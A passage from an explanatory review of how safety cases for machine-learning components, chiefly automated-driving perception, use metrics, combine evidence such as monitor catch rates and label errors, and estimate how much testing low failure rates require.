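The runway system comfortably meets its target of missing at most 1 in 5,000 signs if its errors are independent, but it misses 500 times as many as the target allows if they are fully clustered. Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent and concludes that the calculation can be used to set requirements but not to verify that a system meets them. A detector could satisfy the 10% limit and still miss far too many signs, so testers also have to check on real sequences of images that the system meets the target.

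Errors are likely to cluster because a fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. How much they cluster depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but if an approaching car's reflective surface confuses the detector, the problem persists while that car is in view. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system that loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and crashes into it after five more. A tester needs to know how often that system misses 14 times in a row, which overall recall does not measure.

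### Harmless and dangerous errors

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, so it gives every error the same weight. If ten of a clinic's 1,000 patients are seriously ill, a risk predictor that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses all ten.

A common alternative is the area under the curve (AUC). The usual curve plots the share of ill patients that the predictor flags against the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The predictor that calls everyone healthy gains nothing here, but two predictors with the same AUC can still have very different effects on patients:

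| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Order of patients, highest risk first | 9 ill, 990 healthy, 1 ill | 99 healthy, 10 ill, 891 healthy |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ill patients found if staff examine the first 50 | 9 | 0 |
| Ill patients found if staff examine the first 110 | 9 | 10 |

Predictor A is much safer in a clinic that can examine 50 patients, while predictor B is safer in one that can examine 110. The AUC does not account for how many patients a clinic has the staff to examine, so it cannot show which predictor the clinic should use.

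*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) raises a related objection for pedestrian detection. Later processing can often filter out an occasional false detection, but it is less able to notice a pedestrian the detector missed, and the miss may do more harm. Developers may therefore accept more false detections to get fewer misses, even if a general benchmark score does not improve. The balance was different in SMIRK, because false detections were harder for the driver to correct than misses.

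The direction of an error can matter as much as its type. If a detector places a truck two metres too far away, the car may brake too late, whereas placing it two metres too close only makes the car drive more cautiously. Both boxes can have the same IoU. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a measure that penalises a detector for leaving part of an object uncovered or placing it too far away. In their earlier simulations, the absolute correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mean average precision and 0.925 for a standard detection score combined with this measure.

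Liao and colleagues also compared a detector that used only the car's laser scanner with one that added a scanner at the roadside. The roadside scanner raised ordinary mean average precision, seen from the car, from 57.0% to 67.5%. When they gave more weight to the side of each object nearest the car, the gain shrank to less than one percentage point, because the combined detector tended to place objects slightly too far away.

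In another experiment, the researchers trained a complete driving model to pay more attention to the near side of objects. Its standard detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but its collision rate on a driving benchmark also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%, a reduction of nearly 30%. A team choosing by the standard score would have picked the version with more collisions.

Developers can also make the score reflect the consequences of errors. Gamerdinger and colleagues weight each missed object by how soon it could collide with the car and how badly the collision could injure someone. The most serious misses count sixteen times and the next most serious four times. This is closer to what matters on the road, but a safety case would have to defend the factors of 16 and 4, which are judgements. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which proposes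 an earlier score of this kind, warns that a good result does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, because the score covers only perception.

### When the metric measures a stand-in

The examples so far assume that testers know which patients are ill and where the signs are, but testers often have to use a substitute for that knowledge. Suppose the clinic's developers count patients as seriously ill if they later entered intensive care, because the records include that. This leaves out patients who died before a bed became free and those who avoided intensive care because a doctor treated them early. A predictor could score perfectly while ranking both groups as low risk.

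Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, separate the question of whether a number is reliable from the question of whether it measures the right thing. They propose to justify a metric in two steps:

1. **From concept to conception.** A concept is a broad value such as safety or fairness, and a conception is a specific interpretation of it. Developers first ask what purpose the concept ought to serve in the setting, and then choose the conception that serves it best.
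2. **From conception to metric.** They break the conception into parts that they can measure, explain why each part belongs, and justify the weight that each receives.

In the clinic, the purpose of safety might be to prevent avoidable harm from delay. A suitable conception would be that every seriously ill patient sees a doctor while treatment can still help. Developers could then measure the share of these patients whom a doctor sees in time and the longest wait among them. Both measures depend partly on how the clinic uses the predictor, so the developers would have to study that too. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect that one concept will often need several metrics, and that it must sometimes be divided into narrower concepts first.

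Even if a report includes every available metric, somebody still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of a bank that uses AI to approve loans. The bank could compare approval rates between groups, or compare how often it lends to people who cannot repay, but in almost all cases it cannot optimise all such measures at once. In simulations, equal approval rates sometimes left a disadvantaged group worse off, because more of its members took on loans they could not afford. A full table of results would include both measures but would not show which one to base the decision on. A long list also makes it easier to emphasise the flattering figures, as companies do when they publish only their best environmental results.

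Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that choosing between rival conceptions will remain difficult even with the two steps. They advise developers to at least state their choice and the reasons for it. The choice is somewhat easier in a safety case, because the hazard analysis already identifies the harms that the metrics should track.

### From a gap in the data to a failure on the road

Burton's causal model connects these measurements to accidents. It adapts an older account of how faults in computer systems lead to errors and then to failures. In a learned component, some cause, such as a gap in the training data, leaves the model with an insufficiency, which is a lasting weakness. The weakness has no effect until an input with certain features, called a triggering condition, produces an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not correct it. For the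 sign detector, the chain might run as follows:

| Link | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Few training images show signs behind branches. | Collect more such images. |
| Insufficiency | The model recognises a sign only by its complete outline. | Test it with different parts of the sign hidden. |
| Triggering condition | The car approaches an overgrown sign. | Exclude such roads from the operating conditions. |
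| Error | The detector misses the sign in frame after frame. | Measure runs of misses as well as the average. |
| Failure | The decision component receives too few detections, and the car does not stop. | Check the camera's results against a map. |

A reviewer can use this chain to identify which link a score concerns. A robustness test, for example, provides evidence about an insufficiency. Its result bears on safety only if there is also evidence that the insufficiency leads to dangerous errors and that the rest of the car does not already catch them.

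Burton complains that research has rarely made these connections. Safety engineers have described processes and argument structures without giving detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine learning researchers have improved models one property at a time. The result is a "fragmented landscape of metrics", in which nobody can tell whether the improvements together would make a system acceptably safe. Burton therefore wants researchers who propose a method to show its effect on the overall rate of safety-related failures as well as on the property it targets. Liao and colleagues' driving experiment does roughly this, but only on a benchmark.

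### What a score can contribute

A safety case still needs scores, because without measurements it would rest on opinion. A low score can be enough to show that a component fails a requirement. If the detector finds signs in only 80% of frames in a fair test, it does not meet SR1, however good the rest of the argument is. Scores also let developers compare models and notice when retraining has made one worse. Even mean average precision was informative in Liao and colleagues' simulations, since a correlation of 0.699 is far from zero. Such a correlation helps to rank detectors, but it does not show that the best one is safe enough.

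For a score to help show that a component is safe, a reader has to be able to trace it back to a hazard, as Pai does in deriving the 10% limit from an acceptable number of missed signs. The safety case also has to give the threshold and formula behind the score, the unit of counting, the test conditions and the pattern of the errors. The size and source of the test data matter too. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) reports a recall of 95.66% for a cone detector, based on 2,334 cones found and 106 missed. The sample is large enough to leave little statistical uncertainty, but the method adds further uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the data.

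*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fuller requirement, for a component that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the steering wheel. The component must be right at least 99% of the time in normal day and night conditions, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy may vary by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads. If its confidence drops below 0.80, the car must begin alerting the driver and slowing down within a tenth of a second.

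The component produces at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so an accuracy of 99% would permit 1,800 wrong results in that time, while the other limit permits only one false classification. If an unbroken run of wrong results counts as a single false classification, the component could satisfy both limits and still be wrong for six minutes at a stretch, with the driver's hands off the wheel.

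## How can several measurements be combined into one safety claim?

A car may drive past a stop sign because its detector missed the sign, the detector's tests did not cover that kind of road, or a monitor failed to notice the mistake. Testers usually measure these possibilities separately, with different data. A safety case needs a rule for combining the results into one claim about the car, and a reason to trust that rule.

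*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) derives a rule for combining measurements into one safety claim about a component that reports whether an image contains a stop sign. The dangerous outcome is an unflagged miss, in which the component reports no stop sign when the image contains one, and does not warn the rest of the car that it may be wrong. The claim is that the probability of an unflagged miss is below 0.002 for each image of a stop sign, with 99.99% confidence. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning would be the same with real ones.

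### From test images to real roads

The derivation starts by assuming that the test data are perfect and that the car never leaves its operating conditions, which are public streets in Germany. The testers need only images that contain stop signs, because no other image can produce a miss. If the true miss rate were 0.002, a test on 100,000 such images would produce about 200 misses on average, and no more than one test in 10,000 would produce fewer than 149. So if the component misses fewer than 149 signs, the testers can state with 99.99% confidence that its true miss rate is below 0.002. The formulas below call this upper limit *q*.

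Next comes out-of-scope use. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues put the probability of such use at *s* = 0.0005. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the operating conditions, so they assume the worst, which is that the component misses every sign there:

P(unflagged miss) ≤ *q*(1 − *s*) + *s*

To keep the total at 0.002, *q* must now be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) ÷ (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. The assumption is pessimistic, since a French stop sign looks much like a German one. But *s* grows over time as signs and streets change, so 0.0005 applies only up to a chosen date. If *s* reached 0.002, no test result could support the claim without some way of detecting out-of-scope use.

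A runtime monitor makes the requirement easier to meet. In the example it flags 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. Because 200 is a small sample, the calculation credits the monitor with catching only 30%, the lower limit at 99.99% confidence. With *d* = 0.30 for this catch rate, the formula becomes:

P(unflagged miss) ≤ *q*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) + *s*

The permitted *q* rises to about 0.0021. This step also assumes that the car responds safely to every warning, for example by slowing down or asking the driver to take over.

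The car can detect some out-of-scope use from its satellite position. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of all out-of-scope cases occur outside Germany and that the position check catches 99% of those. The check therefore catches a share *g* = 0.495 of all out-of-scope cases, and the calculation assumes that nothing catches the rest. The last term shrinks from *s* to *s*(1 − *g*), or about 0.00025, so the permitted *q* rises to about 0.0025.

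More advanced detectors, such as SMIRK's safety cage, judge whether an image resembles the development data. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them but not counting their benefit in the calculation. Testers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on familiar images, but measuring how often it catches unfamiliar ones would require a representative out-of-scope sample, which nobody can collect.

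Finally, some labels in the test data are wrong. An annotator may overlook a half-hidden sign, and the test then counts the component's miss as a correct answer. If the label error rate is 0.001 and, in the worst case, every wrong label hides a miss, the true miss rate could be 0.001 higher than the measured one. The permitted measured rate therefore falls from 0.0025 to 0.0015. In the simplest version of the test, the same correction would lower the limit from 149 misses to 64.

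| Evidence included so far | Highest permitted miss rate | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.0020 | Fewer than 149 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | About 106 |
| Runtime monitor | 0.0021 | About 161 |
| Location check | 0.0025 | About 192 |
| Label errors | 0.0015 | About 105 |

At the final limit, misses that the test detects account for just over half of the 0.002 allowance, misses hidden by wrong labels for about a third, and out-of-scope use for an eighth. A team that narrowly failed could therefore improve its labels instead of its model. Halving the label errors would raise the permitted measured rate from 0.0015 to 0.0020.

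### Does the calculation hold up?

Kläs and colleagues write the first term slightly differently. They subtract *s* and *d* together, whereas the exact probability of an unflagged miss within the operating conditions is a product:

| Version | Formula | Permitted *q* before label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kläs and colleagues | *q*(1 − *s* − *d*) + *s*(1 − *g*) | 0.0024982 |
| Exact product | *q*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) + *s*(1 − *g*) | 0.0024977 |

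The approximate total is lower than the exact one by *q* × *s* × *d*, which is about 4 in 10 million here, or one part in 5,000 of the target. This error is on the unsafe side, and it becomes serious when *s* and *d* are large. If 10% of use were out of scope and the monitor caught 90% of misses, the approximate first term would be zero, but the exact term would be 9% of *q*.

The calculation uses five uncertain inputs, and the limit on each has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one limit is wrong could therefore be as high as 5 in 10,000, so the joint confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 99.95%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about separate 95% limits and describes the usual remedy, which is to divide the permitted chance of error among them. Here, each input would need a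 limit at 99.998% confidence to keep the joint confidence at 99.99%. This would make the basic test only slightly stricter, lowering the permitted number of misses by about five.

It is much harder to give a confidence level for the inputs that depend on judgement:

| Input | Source | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Measured on test images | Upper statistical limit |
| Monitor's catch rate | Measured on known misses | Lower statistical limit |
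| Label error rate | Measured by comparing annotators or repeating measurements | Every wrong label hides a miss. |
| Out-of-scope use | Records of past use, with expert judgement | The component misses every sign. |
| Location check | Available data, with expert judgement | No other out-of-scope use is detected. |

Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level, but nobody can show that an expert's estimate of 0.0005 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being too low. If the true value were 0.001, a component at the 0.0025 limit would have an unflagged miss rate of about 0.00225, above the target even with perfect labels.

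The calculation is also less cautious about labels than it looks. It assumes that the monitor catches 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels, the same share as for visible misses, but a sign that an annotator overlooked may be hard for the monitor to catch too. If the monitor catches none of these hidden misses, the permitted measured rate falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011. The label error rate must also be calculated only over images with stop signs. If one image in 100 contains a sign, an error rate of 0.001 across all images could mean that 10% of the images with signs have wrong labels.

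The example is also slightly inconsistent. It tests the monitor on about 200 misses from 100,000 images, but a component with that many misses would fail at every step in the first table. A team with a component good enough to pass would need more images to collect 200 misses, or would have to accept a lower figure for the monitor.

None of these problems undermines the method, and a reviewer can find them because every assumption has its own term. However, the claim covers only missed signs. A component that reported a stop sign in every image would never miss one, and a monitor that flagged every output would catch every mistake. Either would meet the target but make the car useless or dangerous, so the safety case needs separate claims about false detections and false warnings. It also has to relate the miss rate per image to the rate at which the car misses a sign entirely, since misses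 tend to occur on the same signs.

### Why a numerical target is not enough

Kläs and colleagues use the calculation in only one of the safety case's two branches, and a component has to satisfy both. The other branch is an argument that the developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable (the ALARP standard).

Specification, independent testing and arrangements for operation support the claim that the model meets the numerical target. Training and improving the model helps developers reach the target but does not show that they have reached it, and this work counts mainly towards the ALARP branch. There is rarely a fixed standard for how long to search for a better model, so developers can record what each round of improvement gained and show that they stopped only when further work brought little benefit.

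A component could satisfy ALARP and still not be good enough. If the best practicable detector missed one stop sign in 200, its miss rate would be 0.005, well above the target of 0.002. The right response would be to redesign the car or not to use the detector. The target can come from a comparison with existing risks. The minimum endogenous mortality criterion requires that a new technology add very little to the death rate people already face, and the positive risk balance criterion requires that an automated car cause fewer crashes than human drivers do.

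A target alone has the opposite weakness, because it may be easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a new warning against an operator error that carries very little risk. Even an unreliable warning is better than none, so its numerical target could be very lenient. Developers could then meet the target while ignoring cheap improvements that ALARP requires.

Meeting a target on average can also conceal a dangerous situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a large collection of driving images. It found 65% of the people overall, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, weights it by how often those conditions occur, and adds the results:

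P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

The overall detection rate is still 65%, but the method assigns it about 21 times as much uncertainty as a simple pooled count does. The pooled count ignores how few images represent the rare situations and treats the mix of situations as known. Developers could also use the separate estimates to decide whether to collect more foggy images or keep the car off the road in fog.

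### Fault trees and shared causes

The target of 0.002 has to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle, often a fault tree, which is a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to its possible causes. For example, a car may fail to stop at a sign because the brakes do not respond or because its software has no information about the sign. If the car has both a camera and a map of signs, the second cause occurs only when the camera misses the sign and the map also lacks it.

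The diagram joins causes with "or" gates and "and" gates. At an "or" gate, the probability of the event is never more than the sum of the probabilities below it, however the causes are related. At an "and" gate, engineers can multiply the probabilities only if the causes are independent. If they can't assume independence, they know only that the event's probability is no higher than the smallest probability below the gate.

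Whether failures are independent can greatly change the combined failure rate. Suppose two channels look for stop signs and each fails once in 1,000 times. Both fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 times if they always fail together, which is no better than using one channel.

Engineers often describe cases in between with the beta factor (β), the fraction of each channel's failures that come from a shared cause and disable both. For two channels with the same failure probability *p*:

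P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, the pair is about 100 times less reliable than it would be if the channels failed independently. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared causes, so reducing either channel's separate failures hardly helps. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical beta factors of around 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. They are higher when the parts share an environment, a design or maintenance.

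Two learned components may share many things, such as training images, labels and weather conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that technical measures can often separate hardware and software faults. Engineers can use different kinds of sensor to reduce, but not entirely eliminate, the common factors behind weaknesses in performance.

Two sensors with no shared fault can still tend to fail together if the same conditions impair both. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time, and a camera and a laser scanner each miss 5% of signs in fog but only about 0.05% in clear weather. Each then misses about one sign in 1,000 overall, and multiplying those rates predicts that both will miss the same sign one time in a million. Even if their errors are independent in any given weather, both actually miss about one sign in 40,000, which is 25 times the predicted rate.

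Engineers can represent shared causes of failure with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes such as fog to everything they affect. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) compares such a network with a fault tree for a car with two redundant kinds of sensor. The tree treats its basic events as independent, while the network can include the influences they share. Engineers can also add a known common cause to a fault tree as a separate event. Neither diagram accounts for a common cause that nobody has thought of, and the network needs data on how the sensors behave in each condition.

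Dependence between failures can reduce a system's risk. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps that each fail 5% of the time. With the correlation found in its data, the probability that at least one fails is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% under independence, so a process that needs both steps is more likely to succeed. But the probability that both fail is 1.67% instead of 0.25%, which would increase the risk if one step were a backup for the other. A safety case therefore has to describe how the parts work together to establish whether assuming independence is cautious.

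### Can software combine the evidence automatically?

Developers may update a learned component every week, and repeating all these calculations by hand is slow. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes to automate the work with the Composable Assurance Framework. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record that states the property, the measure, the value, the conditions and the evidence. Software then applies three kinds of rule to these records:

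- **Propagation** updates a record when its subject changes, for example when developers add data.
- **Aggregation** combines records from several components.
- **Dependency** makes one claim valid only if others hold. For instance, a performance score might count only if the training run finished properly.

Zhao illustrates the framework with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The propagation rule takes a weighted average:

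(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

If accuracy means the share of documents that are correct, this is right for the collection, but it does not give the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. If half of the users' questions concerned the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents behind the answers would be 0.875, before counting any mistakes by the chatbot.

The aggregation example is more doubtful. Zhao combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 into a voting ensemble and suggests the minimum, 0.6, as a conservative score. Zhao's example of a robustness score is accuracy under attack, the share of attacked inputs a model gets right. If the ensemble acts only when both models agree, it could be right on as few as 40% of inputs, because the models may fail on different ones. Under that voting rule, 60% is the best possible result, so it isn't a conservative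 score.

Adding a third model does not solve the problem. Suppose that three models each answer yes or no to ten inputs, and that each is right on six:

| Inputs | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 5 and 6 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7 and 8 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

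The majority vote is right on only 40% of the inputs, although the lowest of the three models' scores is 60%. If the models' errors were independent, the vote would be right on about 65%, and with the most favourable arrangement of errors it would be right on 90%. The developers cannot tell from the individual scores which case they have, so they have to test the ensemble itself. Taking the minimum does work for some properties. Suppose a proof shows that every model answers correctly on the same images as long as the simulated fog stays below that model's own limit. A majority vote is then also correct on those images up to the lowest of the limits.

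A vote among reviewers can fail almost every time when they all receive the same faulty input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated AI reviewers and estimated how often a two-out-of-three vote would fail on unsafe tasks, using 450 tasks for each type of fault. The failure rate was 0.4% in normal conditions and 99.6% when the reviewers received the same faulty observation. A shared fault in a computation raised the rate from 0.2% to 82%.

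Automation also cannot guarantee that two results belong in the same argument. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two well-supported steps may not form a well-supported chain, because the first may not establish what the second requires. For example, one test might show that a detector finds 95% of stop signs somewhere within 80 metres, while another shows that the car can stop if the sign is detected at 80 metres. Both results could be correct, yet the car could still fail to stop because the detector found the sign at only 20 metres. Reynolds recommends comparing the system, population, conditions, outcome and period wherever one step relies on another.

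The framework is more convincing as a way to track evidence. When developers change one component, the software can identify every claim that depends on it, repeat the relevant checks and block a release that breaks a rule. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) has a similar practical aim, and lets data scientists prepare evidence for assurance cases with the programming tools they already use. Zhao accepts that the framework works best with quantifiable evidence and proposes signed expert reviews for matters with no good metric. Herd and colleagues are also cautious about full automation. They note that current safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, and they leave combining several components to future work.

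### The trouble with trust scores

Some evaluations combine all their measurements into a single weighted score. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, on ten qualities from 0 to 100. It then adds the ratings with fixed weights to produce a "Composite Trust Score". Security has a weight of 0.08, so under this formula an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on everything else would get 92.

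Because a good average can hide a severe failure, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if the score for security, for faithfulness to the tools' output or for consistent execution is 29.9 or lower. This helps, but an agent that scores 30 for security and 100 for everything else still gets 94.4. Low scores for the other seven qualities do not trigger the cap, and averaging over tasks can again hide a severe failure. In their tests, GPT-5 hit the cap on two of nine tasks, both attacks, and still averaged 80.6.

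*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that no choice of positive weights can stop a weighted average from sometimes ranking a system that fails completely on a critical quality above one that doesn't. Suppose the critical quality has weight *w*. A system that scores 0 on that quality and 1 on all the others gets a total of 1 − *w*, while a system that scores *b* on everything gets *b*. The first system ranks higher whenever *b* is less than 1 − *w*. With a weight of 0.08, for example, it gets 0.92 and ranks above a system that scores 0.90 on everything.

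Kläs and colleagues' calculation also lets a strength offset a weakness, since a better monitor permits a less accurate detector. But the monitor acts on the detector's own misses, and the formula gives the size of its effect. A weighted score can combine measures that have no such connection. *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML* (2024), for instance, proposes a score that adds up measures as different as crashes and privacy, so good privacy practices could offset crashes in the score without preventing any. Reynolds argues that evaluators have to ask whether a gain in one quality may acceptably compensate for a failure in another, a question that putting both on a scale from 0 to 100 does not answer.

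A more elaborate formula does not solve the problem either. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) uses methods designed to rank web pages to spread trust through a diagram of a system's requirements and components, starting from the items a person chooses to trust. In a hypothetical system whose accuracy nobody has measured, accuracy scores 0.18 when the trusted items are accuracy and reliability, and 0 when they are reliability and the fallback plan.

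A safer rule is to set a separate limit for each critical error and reject any system that exceeds one. The sign detector's requirements SR1, SR2 and SR3 already set such limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends comparing each limit with the upper confidence bound on the error rate rather than the measured rate. Developers could then use a weighted score to choose among the systems that pass.

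## How much testing does a low failure rate need?

A separate limit for each critical error is useful only if developers can run enough tests to show that the component stays below it. Suppose a component completes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true probability of failure in each test is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*:

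(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a component passes *n* tests without failing, the testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below a given limit, they need a number of failure-free tests equal to about 3 divided by that limit. If the component fails once, the total number of tests they need rises to about 4.7 divided by the limit.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure |
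|---|---|---|
| The car misses fewer than one stop sign in 200. | 600 signs | 950 signs |
| The runway alert misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. | 15,000 signs | 24,000 signs |
| A driverless car causes fewer deaths per mile than US drivers did in 2013. | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| Critical software fails less than once in a billion hours. | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

An ordinary test programme could support either of the claims about signs. But three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so 1,000 copies of the software running day and night would still need more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates this low, even for software designed to tolerate its own faults. Littlewood and Strigini described the same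 limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), and later recalled that requirements of one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper.

The figure for cars comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

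### Tests that repeat one another

The 3/*n* rule counts independent tests, and successive video frames of one sign are far from independent. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would give as much information. For *n* frames, with *m* frames of each sign and a correlation *ρ* (rho) between the results for any two frames of the same sign:

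effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a test has 100,000 frames, with 200 from each of 500 signs, and a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same sign. The effective sample size is 100,000 ÷ 100.5, or about 1,000. If the detector finds the sign in every frame, the testers can claim a miss rate below roughly 0.3%, not the 0.003% that 100,000 independent frames would support. Using 2,000 frames of each sign would bring the test to a million frames, but the effective sample size would still be about 1,000. Filming another 500 signs would double it.

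The correction also affects the calculation by Kläs and colleagues, which allows up to 148 misses in 100,000 images. If those images were as closely related as these frames, even a test with no misses could not show with 99.99% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.002.

Testers seldom know how correlated their test results are. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let an assessor state their confidence that test results depend on one another, and account for that uncertainty in the reliability claim.

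### Tests that match real use

A failure rate also depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of images in clear weather and 2% in fog. Its overall failure rate depends on the share of fog:

- **Test set with 1% fog:** 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%
- **Route with 10% fog:** 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 2% = 0.29%

The detector is the same in both cases, but it fails more than twice as often on the route as in the test.

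A perfect test result can be even more misleading. If the detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent images, the testers can claim a failure rate below 0.1% for that mix of weather. But only 30 of the images show fog, so the failure rate in fog could be nearly 10%. On the route with 10% fog, the overall rate could then be about 1%, ten times the claimed limit.

Developers often choose test data that departs from the operational profile, such as the deliberately hard verification data in AMLAS. To estimate a failure rate in use, they then have to reweight the test results or collect a separate sample from ordinary journeys. The profile may also change after release.

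### Estimating failure cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the operational profile with robustness tests. Their method estimates the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong, in four steps:

1. Divide the range of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest pair of examples with different labels indicates how small the cells must be.
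2. Estimate how often an input in real use will fall in each cell, by smoothing the recorded data into a continuous distribution.
3. Try random inputs from each cell and count the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Weight each cell's failure rate by how often inputs fall in it, and add the results.

The last step is the same weighted sum that Herd and colleagues use for driving conditions, but with far smaller cells. Dong and colleagues first applied it to a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by the profile. The weighted rate was higher because points were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes.

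The model's error on ordinary test points was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. If those points followed the operational profile, both figures estimate the same probability, so anyone using them in a safety case would have to explain the gap. One possible cause is the treatment of cells that contain no recorded data. Nobody knows the correct label there, so the method treats the model's majority answer as correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell is therefore scored as having no errors there.

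The published upper limit of 0.4899% is also doubtful. It fits the paper's formula only if the value listed as the variance is the standard deviation. If the value is the variance, as labeled, the limit should be about 0.9%.

Images are much harder to divide into cells. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each in half would produce 2 to the power of 196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile from those, and test only a random sample of cells.

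On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this method estimated a 31.5% failure rate for a normally trained model that got only 8.5% of ordinary test images wrong. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, cut the estimate to 9.7% but raised the ordinary test error to 16.3%. The estimate assumes that all small changes to the pixels within a cell are equally likely, but a real camera produces particular kinds of change, such as blur or dimmer light. Without evidence about those changes, a team could not tell which model would fail less often in use.

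Dong and colleagues also tried the method on three applications:

- **A simulated underwater vehicle** recognises six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage. The researchers traced a wrong label through a fault tree to the loss of a safe distance. They wanted to base the safety target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found too little data, so the estimate had no numerical target to meet.
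- **A wheeled robot** recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall.
- **CORONET**, a medical tool, predicts the severity of COVID-19 in patients with cancer from 11 inputs. Here the method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples.

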